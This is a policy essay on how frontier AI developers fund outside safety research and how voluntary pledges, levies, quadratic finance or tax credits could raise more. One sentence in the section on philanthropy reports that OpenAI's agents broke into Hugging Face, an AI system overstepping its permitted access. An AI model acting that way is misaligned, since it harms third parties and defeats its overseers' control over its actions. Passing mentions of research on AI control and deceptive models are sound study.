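The AI Safety Fund has the clearest record of turning promises into grants. It began with just over $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes it as a $12 million initiative. The fund's four corporate donors founded the Forum, a nonprofit that Amazon and Meta have since joined. The other donors were Jaan Tallinn, an individual philanthropist, and three grant-making organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum does not publish what each gave. If all eight had given equally, each would have contributed $1.5 million, and the four companies $6 million in total.

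The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, which had managed the fund from the start, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over before the second round. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. It announced no new contributions in its report.

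The change of manager gave the industry more control over the fund. Executives from six developers sit on the Forum's board, and the Forum now awards money that came partly from philanthropists. The executives do not necessarily pick the projects, but applicants no longer deal with a manager outside the industry.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, runs a larger pool called the Alignment Project, which it says started in July 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services would provide computing resources. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution of unstated size from Microsoft, which helped bring the total to £27 million.

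OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of that total, and nearly half of the £12 million that the project added in February. Business Today (2026) reports that the gift is $7.5 million and that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers it. The project has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each researcher. OpenAI has therefore probably paid or is committed to paying, though the awards don't prove that its money has arrived.

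Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The company's partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, with support from Google's charitable arm. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists two award sizes, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, and a deadline of 8 August 2026. The $10 million is the maximum from all five funders combined, so Google's share could be most of it or very little.

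Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, offers credits instead of money. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it promises up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its service for training existing models further. The research must concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Even if the credits are valued at full price, it would take 200 maximum-size grants to reach $10 million.

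### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can give far more than any of the pooled funds because it owns a stake in the company. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation gave little until recently, making $7.6 million of grants in 2024, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*.

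Some of its earlier money did go to shared safety research. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a grants database, lists many awards for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. These awards include the two $950,000 grants in the table.

The foundation's newer safety money is in a programme called AI Resilience. The programme's head, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four fields: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the third is mainly about making AI models safe, although tests for biological or hacking ability could overlap with it. An equal split would give model safety about $32.5 million, more than the AI Safety Fund has given away since 2023. The OpenAI Foundation has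 not published a breakdown by field, and on 1 October 2026 its website still presented Zaremba's essay as the latest news on the programme.

The model safety grants are meant to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research. This work is close to shared safety research as defined here, provided the recipients publish their results.

Zaremba also expected the foundation to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research over a longer period. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the first eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million. The article is machine-written and gives no source for these figures. Even if the figures are right, they do not show how much went to safety research, since the foundation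 also funds medicine, community groups and work on jobs.

### Anthropic's promise of shares

In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The shares could be worth far more than every gift to shared safety research so far. For each $100 billion of the company's value, they would be worth $5 billion, and a hundredth of them would be worth $50 million.

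Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) does not reserve any of the company's public benefit fund for safety research. It explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. The fund is for other ways of pursuing the company's mission, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups, and the document's main example is helping workers displaced by AI. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) similarly describes support for nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact.

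Under these descriptions, the fund could give money to an independent safety institute. But Anthropic keeps safety research inside the company because that research is partly profitable, and names other causes for the fund. Safety research with little commercial value, such as building deceptive models to study them, could therefore get money from neither the company nor the fund.

The promise resembles a levy in that the fund's stake can grow with the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If a company worth $100 billion at the baseline grew to $150 billion, the fund's stake could rise from 5 to 7 per cent, and its value from $5 billion to $10.5 billion. But the board decides whether to add the shares, whereas a country's dues to the World Health Organization are set by a compulsory formula.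 The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic keeps control of the spending. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

### Six hours of revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported. The original AI Safety Fund would cost a company of that size very little:

$10 million ÷ $50,000 million = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent.

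That fund had eight donors and has lasted three years, so the burden on each was smaller still. OpenAI's own 2026 gifts to the Alignment Project and to research on children come to $9.5 million, or 0.019 per cent of its annual revenue. The large British gambling companies were giving about 0.1 per cent of their gross gambling yield when ministers pressed them to give more.

The sums in the table, excluding the two broad promises, total about $33 million. That includes the full $12 million and $10 million pools, parts of which came from philanthropists and a government agency. OpenAI alone takes in $33 million in about six hours. Including all $130 million of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, whatever their subject, would raise the total to $163 million, or roughly 29 hours of OpenAI's revenue.

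These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the younger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller in 2023, so their first gifts were a larger share of their revenue than the same sums would be today. Comparing gifts with revenue also ignores whether a company makes a profit. Neither point applies to Google or Microsoft, which each already had more than $200 billion in annual revenue in 2023.

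Philanthropists have given much larger sums. The research group Resolution received a grant of $160 million, almost five times the $33 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has given $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That grant is about as large as the entire Alignment Project, which has many government, corporate and charitable backers.

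Developers benefit from this philanthropy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, relying on expertise that philanthropists had already paid to build. This is consistent with free riding but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI may have paid Redwood for the investigation and the findings may be useful to others.

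Philanthropy is not a fully independent comparison either, because some of the money may come from the AI industry's shareholders and staff. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value them.

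Developers' gifts to outsiders have been small in total, as predicted. A shortage of good projects could also explain this, since few researchers may be able to use more money. The Alignment Project's experience is evidence against that explanation at the present scale, because it found over 60 projects worth funding and awarded its £27 million in a single round. It is weaker evidence about whether the field could absorb $1 billion. A low share of revenue also doesn't prove that research is underfunded, because more research might be worth less than it cost.

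### Who gives

OpenAI or its foundation made every gift of money in the table that came from a single giver and has a published amount. In a simple model with unequal firms, the firm that values the research most pays for all of it, so this looks like strong support for the prediction that a few givers dominate.

But it could equally reflect which companies disclose what they give. Anthropic and Amazon have not put a price on the computing power they gave the Alignment Project, and Microsoft has not published its contribution. Google's share of the multi-agent fund is reported only as part of a joint total. If Anthropic's computing power were worth £10 million, Anthropic would have given the Alignment Project more than OpenAI did.

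The list of donors is longer than the simplest theory predicts. Six developers have given something: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Meta is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that does not appear in the table. Amazon and Meta are missing from the AI Safety Fund's list of supporters, although as members they have a say in the Forum, which now runs the fund. They may have been content to let others pay, or they may have joined after the founders had raised the money, and the Forum has announced no later appeal for contributions.

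Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic donor, supports all three of the large pools and may have been as important as any company in getting them started. Without its money and that of other philanthropists and governments, the developers might have given less, because each would have been paying for a smaller programme, or more, to fill the gap. The published totals are consistent with either possibility.

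### Useful research and gifts in kind

Much of the work developers fund is useful to them. One AI Safety Fund grant produced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Another grant is producing about 1,000 prompts on the misuse of bacteria. Developers need such tests before they release a model, and sharing a test means each developer doesn't have to write its own.

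The same tests are useful to regulators and the public, so a fund with no ties to industry might have chosen them too. The virology test is available to regulators and academics as well as to company safety teams. The bacterial prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would help attackers. This caution is reasonable, but it means the work is not yet fully shared.

Thinking Machines' grants are more closely tied to its business. The company releases open-weight models, and research on several of its suggested topics would make such releases safer, including work on safeguards that survive further training by others. Every funded researcher also learns to use Tinker. But the company also suggests studying how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, and how much harm a determined attacker could do with a released model. The results could give regulators a reason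 to restrict its products.

The multi-agent fund is harder to reconcile with the prediction. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting multi-agent safety unless others paid for it, but Google DeepMind is now helping to pay for it. The field may have become more valuable to developers as they began to sell agents that work together, in which case the general theory still holds and only the 2024 forecast was wrong. Google DeepMind may also have contributed because a charity, a philanthropic funder and a government agency share the cost.

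Developers have even less control over what the Alignment Project funds. A government institute runs it, and its advisory board includes university professors, the head of Redwood Research and a Google DeepMind scientist. One of the professors, Zico Kolter, is also on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, welcomed independent teams that test different assumptions and described the gift as a complement to the company's internal work. If so, OpenAI gains from research it does not choose, because its staff can build on the results. A proper test of whether developers favour useful work would compare the applications they funded with those they rejected, but funders rarely publish the latter.

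Two of the ten entries in the table are gifts in kind: computing power from Anthropic and Amazon, and credits from Thinking Machines. Anthropic's gift of shares also costs the company no cash at the outset. The proportion of the total value that comes from these non-cash gifts is unknown, because nobody has published what the computing power was worth or how many credits Thinking Machines has handed out.

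A company with idle chips can give away computing power for little more than the cost of electricity, while the researcher receives something with a high market price. This would explain why a firm might prefer to give credits rather than cash. The saving disappears when chips are scarce. Anthropic has said that demand for its computing power exceeds its capacity, so it may be giving outside researchers hours that it could have sold. Researchers also need the credits, because few universities can afford enough computing power for experiments on large models. A cash grant might go straight back to a developer or cloud company to buy it.

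### Promises and the threat of regulation

Several of the promises coincided with political events. The four companies created the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. Transformer noted that the Alignment Project began a week after the White House called for similar funding. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the project at the AI Impact Summit in India. OpenAI announced its $2 million in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, after signing a charter on children's safety at the Paris Peace Forum.

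A summit differs from a threat of regulation. Governments like to have something to announce at summits, so a company that had already decided to give might wait for one, and the summit would then affect the date of the gift but not its size. In British gambling, by contrast, ministers already had the power to impose a levy when the largest operators promised to give more.

The OpenAI Foundation is a better example of official influence. In October 2025 OpenAI finalised an agreement with regulators that left the nonprofit's board in charge of the company but made it easier for investors to profit. The foundation's giving grew rapidly afterwards. OpenAI had wanted the regulators' agreement, which gave it a reason to show that its nonprofit did real charitable work. But the foundation also became much richer on paper as OpenAI grew, so it could have given more anyway.

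Anthropic's promise of shares has a plausible commercial explanation. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reports that the company made it during preparations for a record-breaking stock market listing, as the public was becoming more hostile to AI. A founder or board that wants to set shares aside also has a practical reason to do so before outside investors buy in.

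None of the money in the table came through the White House accord on AI of September 2026 or the proposed industry standards body. Founding an industry body does not in itself pay for much research. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body that publishes guidance on testing and managing risk, had operating revenue of only $3 million in its 2025 financial year. In its last two financial years, between 55 and 61 per cent of its spending went to programmes, and the rest went to administration and fundraising. A new standards body could depend heavily on safety research without contributing to it.

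Seven of the ten entries date from 2026, when governments were discussing AI regulation almost constantly. Any gift made that year would fall close to some bill or summit, so the timing barely tests the prediction. A better test would identify the moments of greatest regulatory danger in advance and compare giving before and after each one. It would also need a group of similar developers that faced no such danger, which is hard to find because the leading developers sell worldwide and face many of the same governments.

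### Research inside the companies

The developers' best defence is that counting only their gifts to outsiders makes them seem less generous than they are. They also employ their own safety researchers, give them access to unreleased models and publish some of the results. An interpretability paper by Anthropic's staff is as useful to a university or a rival as one funded by a grant. Published in-house research therefore belongs in the voluntary total.

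Developers' spending on their own safety work is probably much larger than their gifts. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, without giving a figure. The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's rough estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on research computing would devote $60 million of it to safety, excluding researchers' salaries. That is five times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

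Only part of the $60 million would fund shared research, because some would go to work that the company keeps secret and some to making its own products work as intended. If half the money produced published results, the company would contribute $30 million of shared research for each $1 billion, and if a tenth did, $6 million. One week at one company is also a poor guide to a year at another, and Anthropic chose the labels that separate safety from other research.

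In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about weaknesses and dangerous abilities they discover in their models, and about threats against those models. A warning about a new method of attack could be worth more to a rival than a research grant. The Forum hopes to extend the arrangement, but for now it mainly benefits members, which makes it closer to a club good than a public good.

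Company researchers can also study a model while it is still in training and change how the company builds the next one, which researchers paid by an outside fund would struggle to do. But their employer decides what they may publish. Anthropic says it does safety research in-house because the work has commercial value, so its safety budget is weak evidence that it would pay for research without such value.

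Developers disclose too little for anyone to tell whether their total contribution to shared safety research is closer to $50 million or $500 million a year. To settle this, each company would need to report what it spends on safety research, how much of that spending leads to published work, and how much money it has transferred to outside funds.

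## How a levy or a conditional pledge could work for frontier developers

A developer may hold back from funding shared safety research because it expects its rivals to do the same. It could instead pledge money on the condition that they also pay. A government could encourage such pledges by adding public money, or it could require developers to pay a levy.

### Pledges that take effect only if others join

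In a threshold scheme, an organiser names the cost of a project and asks for pledges. If the pledges cover the cost, the organiser collects the money and the project goes ahead. Otherwise, nobody pays. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) proved that under certain conditions this scheme funds a project whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs.

The $10 million project is worth $4 million to each of five developers, so none would pay for it alone. If each promises $2 million under a threshold scheme, each stands to gain $2 million after paying its share. No firm then has a reason to promise less, because cutting its promise by even a dollar would stop the project and lose the firm that gain.

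The scheme doesn't fix how much each firm pays. Any split that adds up to $10 million, with no firm paying more than $4 million, is also stable. If two firms refuse, the other three can pay $3.33 million each and still gain $0.67 million each. They might not agree to this, since players in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues often gave up a gain rather than let someone free ride. The organiser can rule out free riding by requiring all five firms to sign for $2 million each, but then any one firm can block the scheme.

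Bagnoli and Lipman's proof assumes that each firm knows what the project is worth to all the others. It also excludes outcomes that persist only because every firm is certain the project will fail. For example, if all five firms promise nothing, no single firm can rescue the project. But a refundable promise costs nothing if the project fails, so a firm that sees any chance of success does better by making one.

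Threshold schemes work best for projects that nobody can scale down. A firm that withholds a dollar from a general research fund loses only a dollar's worth of research, so such funds attract too little money. For goods that come in several sizes, Bagnoli and Lipman needed a more complicated scheme with repeated rounds of giving. An organiser could avoid that complication by offering a single large item, such as a $100 million institute that opens only if the firms fund it in full. The organiser would also have to return the money if pledges fell short. If the firms promised $96 million, returning all of it would look absurd, but firms that expected the organiser to relent would promise less in the first place.

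### Paying those who sign when others refuse

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains that a pledge needing every signature is fragile. A firm that expects a rival to refuse gains nothing by signing, and loses a little if signing takes up its lawyers' time. The rival may think the same way, so pessimism alone can stop a project that all five firms want.

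Under Tabarrok's solution, if too few firms sign, the organiser pays those that did. The table shows what one developer gains when the $10 million project needs five signatures at $2 million each and this payment is $0.5 million.

| Terms | Other four sign: firm signs | Other four sign: firm refuses | Another firm refuses: firm signs | Another firm refuses: firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | $2 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
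| Refund and failure payment | $2 million | 0 | $0.5 million | 0 |

With the failure payment, each firm does better by signing, whatever the others do. All five firms therefore sign, the project goes ahead and the organiser pays nothing extra. If one firm refused, the organiser would owe the other four $2 million in total, so a philanthropist or government would need to guarantee the payment.

The result is less certain when the organiser does not know what the project is worth to each firm. If it is worth only $1.5 million to the fifth developer, that firm will refuse to pay $2 million and the project will stop. In one of Tabarrok's examples, the group is large, members' values for the project are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and a profit-seeking organiser sets the terms. The project then goes ahead only half the time. An organiser that wanted research rather than profit could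 ask for less money and succeed more often.

The failure payment can also vary with the size of each promise. According to *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), such a scheme always succeeds in theory if the possible bonuses total no more than the project's net value. For the five developers, that limit is $10 million, which is the project's $20 million value minus its $10 million cost.

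Laboratory results are encouraging. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found that campaigns succeeded more often when early contributors were offered refund bonuses. A later experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), asked owners whether to sell assets that a buyer wanted only if enough of them agreed. Owners who held out could earn more, much like a developer that lets others pay. In the second half of the sessions, bonuses raised the number of sales by 35 per cent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. Tabarrok invented the scheme and took part in this research, so tests by others would be useful. The experiments also did not involve companies competing with each other for customers, as frontier developers do.

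AI researchers have already proposed a conditional pledge for a different purpose. Under a Windfall Clause, developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profit they make from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, propose that the promise should bind only if every competitor signs. Each firm then has less to lose if a rival wins, and so less reason to neglect safety in order to win. In their model, a firm that has a modest lead and considers a rival's victory 80 per cent as bad as a disaster takes risks that leave a 75 per cent chance of disaster. That chance falls to 55 per cent if all the firms promise half the prize to causes they mostly approve of. But the donations would come only after somebody had built the AI, which is too late to pay for research on making it safe.

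### Matching and quadratic finance

In the basic example, a government grant of up to $20 million would only replace the firms' own giving. If the government instead matched the five firms' giving dollar for dollar, they would still give $20 million, for a total of $40 million. To reach $100 million, the best total for the five, the government would have to add $4 for each dollar they gave.

A plain match rewards a project that one firm wants as generously as a project that all of them want. Under *quadratic finance*, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019, the public contribution depends on how many firms give. The fund adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result:

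total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where each c is one firm's contribution.

| Contributions to a project | Firms pay ($ million) | Fund adds ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm gives $5 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two firms give $2.5 million each | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Five firms give $1 million each | 5 | 20 | 25 |

When five firms give equal amounts, another dollar from any of them adds $5 to the project, which exactly offsets the benefit to others that each firm would otherwise ignore. In the basic example, each developer gives $4 million and the fund adds $80 million, bringing total research to $100 million. When the developers are unequal, the total is the same, and the small firms that previously gave nothing give $1 million each.

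Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory fee for every developer that trains a model above a certain size. Developers would pay the fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. The fee would rise with *effective compute*, the number of calculations in training multiplied by a measure of how efficiently the developer uses them. The proceeds would be spent using quadratic finance.

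The fee would also depend on risk. Independent experts and developers would be surveyed regularly on how likely various disasters were, and would be paid more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to be honest would earn the most by being honest themselves. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. American nuclear operators once paid a cruder fee based on a plant's power output, which gave them little reason to run the plant more carefully.

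Developers would then propose safety projects with outside researchers and choose which to support, and the fund would add money using the quadratic finance formula. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and quadratic finance need more testing.

The small number of developers creates two further problems. First, firms could collude. A firm with a $5 million project that helps only itself could ask four rivals to put in $1 million each and return the favour later. The project would then receive $25 million instead of $5 million. Trout would fine firms that did this and reward whistleblowers, but five companies that already meet regularly could make such deals quietly. Second, if the government raises the levy whenever the fund has to add more, each firm would know that its own gift increased its tax bill, and in the basic example the total would reach only about $56 million. Setting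 the levy in advance would avoid this.

Even without these problems, the formula counts only the preferences of those who contribute. In the basic example, it produces $100 million, the best amount for the developers, although $1,000 million would be best for everyone.

### Letting firms choose between research boards

In 1993 Paul Romer proposed a levy that an industry would impose on itself. Firms would first ask the American government to confirm that the research they wanted was a real public good for their industry. They would then vote, and if enough agreed, every firm, including those that had voted against the levy, would have to pay a tax on its sales.

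The money would go to investment boards instead of the treasury, and each firm would decide which board received its share. Dissatisfied firms could move their money to another board or start a new one. Romer expected this competition to keep the boards efficient, because a board that wasted money would lose its income. Being able to switch boards might also have satisfied the British potato growers who voted to abolish their levy because they saw too little benefit from it.

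In an industry of only five developers, one firm could set up a board that spent the firm's money on research into its own products. The law could prevent this by requiring each board to have at least three unrelated payers and to publish its results. Firms would still favour research with commercial value and, as in other industry votes, would have no reason to set the rate as high as the public interest requires.

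### A pooled fund, insurance and a tax credit

Other proposals would pay for particular kinds of safety work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pool money for outside experts to test their models. Each developer might give 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on pleasing the company it was testing. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

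Capital spending is an awkward basis for these payments because a developer that builds its own data centres would pay much more than one that rents the same number of chips. The scheme would also be voluntary, and a company that expected a harsh assessment would have the strongest reason to stay out.

Compulsory insurance would bring in such companies. The mutual insurer that Trout proposed in 2025, which would fund research, could charge careless developers more, unlike an ordinary levy on revenue. Trout would bar firms from avoiding the mutual by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. However, insurance can make firms less careful because someone else bears their losses, so the benefit depends on how closely the insurer monitors them.

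A tax credit would reward developers for doing more research themselves. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel proposes a 25 per cent credit for developers that increase their spending on safety and security research from the previous year and publish the findings. In the basic example, a 25 per cent credit on all giving would raise the total by $6.7 million, from $20 million to $26.7 million, and would cost the government the same amount.

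The value of a tax incentive depends on whether it reduces a company's taxable income or the tax itself. Haykel gives the example of a company that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research, and treats the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, that exemption would save the company only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar of research, whereas a true credit would save the full $10 million. Even a true credit would be worth nothing to a company that owed no tax, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies the credit in cash or let them sell it.

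### Who would pay a levy, and on what

Before imposing a levy on frontier developers, a legislature would have to define them. New York has a definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a "large frontier developer" has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that only use or build on other firms' models are exempt.

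A sharp revenue threshold gives a growing company a reason to stay just below it. With a 1 per cent levy and a $500 million threshold, a firm with $499 million of revenue would pay nothing and one with $500 million would owe $5 million. Charging only the revenue above $500 million would remove the jump, and would cut the bill of a firm with $50 billion of revenue by only 1 per cent.

The *levy base*, the quantity on which the government charges the levy, affects how firms behave. The table gives three invented levies that would each raise $50 million from one developer.

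| Levy base | Charge | How the firm could reduce its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.1% of $50 billion | Count AI sales as sales of something else |
| Computing power | $1 million per 10²⁶ calculations, for 5 × 10²⁷ calculations | Train less, or train more efficiently |
| Research spending | 0.5% of $10 billion | Do less research, or record it as a product cost |

Revenue is the simplest base for a levy, because companies already report it and a low rate would hardly change what they do. But a company that sells AI as part of a search engine or office package would have to say how much of the price was for the AI. The law would also need a rule for sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the developer receives $80, the levy could apply to either sum. A developer that gave its models away would pay nothing, even if they were as dangerous as its rivals'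 models.

A levy on computing power would reach such a developer. It would also discourage training, which critics of the AI race might welcome. But the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. If a developer learned to train the same model with half the calculations, its $50 million bill would fall to $25 million. Trout's measure of effective compute would correct for this, although officials would have to estimate each firm's efficiency. Safety experiments use computing power too, so lawmakers would have to tax them or decide which to exempt.

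Research spending is the worst of the three bases because the levy would make safety research more expensive along with all other research. Exempting safety research would encourage firms to relabel other research as safety research.

Developers define what counts as a token, so they could change the definition to reduce a token tax. Representative Greg Casar's bill would therefore calculate the tax on both tokens and revenue and charge the larger amount, according to the TaxProf Blog post *NY Times*.

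### Setting the rate

A developer with $50 billion of revenue would pay $50 million a year under a 0.1 per cent levy and $500 million under a 1 per cent levy. Five such developers would together pay $250 million or $2.5 billion. If a developer passed on the whole cost, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 2 cents or 20 cents. The 1 per cent rate is close to the 1.1 per cent that British online gambling companies pay.

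The levy has to exceed what the firms already contribute, or it will only crowd out voluntary research. Even 0.1 per cent of one large developer's revenue is more than all the known gifts to outside safety research, excluding the broad promises, but the value of the developers' published in-house research is unknown. A levy of $50 million could therefore replace existing work, while one of $2.5 billion would probably exceed its value.

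Nobody can calculate the best rate from this evidence. A legislature could start at 0.1 per cent, require developers to report what they already spend, and allow the rate to rise if the fund was turning away good projects.

### Collecting the money

Governments already charge large technology companies for the cost of supervising them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission collects a fee from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It divides the cost largely according to how many users each service has, and no company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit.

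Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had explained how it counted users only in its decisions on individual companies, when the law required a general rule called a delegated act. The court did not object to the fee itself, and it left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. A government introducing an AI levy could avoid this problem by putting the full method of calculation in the law or in regulations the law clearly allows.

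The EU's profit limit would be a poor model for AI. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many people use its service, and profitable companies pay more to cover the shortfall. Applied to frontier developers, the rule would charge Google but exempt OpenAI and Anthropic for as long as they were unprofitable.

Britain avoids this by basing its online safety fees on revenue. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, charges online services with at least £250 million of relevant worldwide revenue, but exempts those with less than £10 million of revenue from the United Kingdom. Ofcom expected the rate to be about 0.02 to 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a developer with $50 billion of relevant revenue would pay $10 million to $15 million.

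New York's law is the closest precedent because it charges frontier developers themselves. Under the text in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law and may not operate a frontier model in the state without paying. A firm that pays late can owe a penalty equal to the overdue amount. The state's financial regulator will have to decide whether firms share the cost equally or by revenue, because the section does not specify this. Its broad power to make rules should help it avoid the Commission's mistake. The law may still face a challenge from the federal government, which has told its agencies to contest state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

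All three charges fund supervision rather than research. The American gas surcharge and the British gambling levy are better precedents for funding research. New York has its own example in energy, where a State Senate budget bill let a public authority fund part of its research from a charge on gas and electric companies.

### Awarding the grants

One body can collect the levy and another can choose the projects. Tax officials and financial regulators are good at auditing companies but have little experience of judging interpretability research. Britain separates the two tasks for its gambling levy.

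Researchers funded by the levy would also need access to the developers' models. The levy law could require each developer that pays to give approved researchers secure access. Otherwise, developers could limit the research by refusing access, even though they no longer controlled the money. The law could also require grant recipients to publish their results unless a review found that publication would help attackers.

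The fund could also combine several of these methods. It might award most of its grants through expert review and use quadratic finance for the rest, so that developers could point out useful work without controlling the whole budget. It could fund a large institute through an assurance contract, in which pledges are binding only if they reach a set total. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* recommends assurance contracts when people already know what they want to fund and quadratic finance when they need to find out.

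### American proposals to tax AI

American politicians proposed many taxes on AI companies in 2026. The table summarises six of the proposals, using reports by Osmonbekov and three articles from Roll Call: *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) and *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

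| Proposer | What the tax would fall on | Main uses of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Worker programmes and unemployment benefits |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half of each large AI company's shares, once | Payments to the public, education, health care and housing |
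| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Electricity that data centres use | Health care, education and jobs |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centres | Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI |
| State senator Mallory McMorrow, Michigan | Tokens in commercial use | Apprenticeships |

None of these proposals reserves money for AI safety research. Kelly's bill comes closest, because its aims include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", but the programmes it lists are for workers and small businesses. Sanders's bill would address safety through ownership, giving a public board votes it could use to block harmful developments.

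The proposals leave out safety research, although Casar's tax would raise enough to fund it. At 3 per cent, the tax would take $1.5 billion a year from a developer with $50 billion of revenue, and a thirtieth of that would match a separate 0.1 per cent levy for research. The sponsors are mainly worried about unemployment and inequality, which are also the reasons Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports higher taxes. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor when Kelly introduced his in September, so amending either to include research would probably have no effect soon.

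### Objections and possible replies

A levy could lead developers to cut their own safety research. Suppose a firm spends $30 million a year on safety research that it publishes, and then has to pay a $50 million levy. If it stopped its own work completely, total research spending would rise by only $20 million.

The government could reduce the levy by 50 cents for each extra dollar a firm spends on published research. If the firm raised its own spending to $40 million, it would pay a levy of $45 million, for a total of $85 million. Rewarding only the increase, as Haykel's tax credit is meant to do, avoids paying for work the firm would have done anyway. But if the government compares each year with the one before, a firm that spends more this year makes next year's reduction harder to earn. A fixed starting point, such as average spending in the three years before the law, would avoid this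 but favour firms that had previously spent little, much as the first proposal for the British gambling levy did. Either way, auditors would have to decide what counted as safety research.

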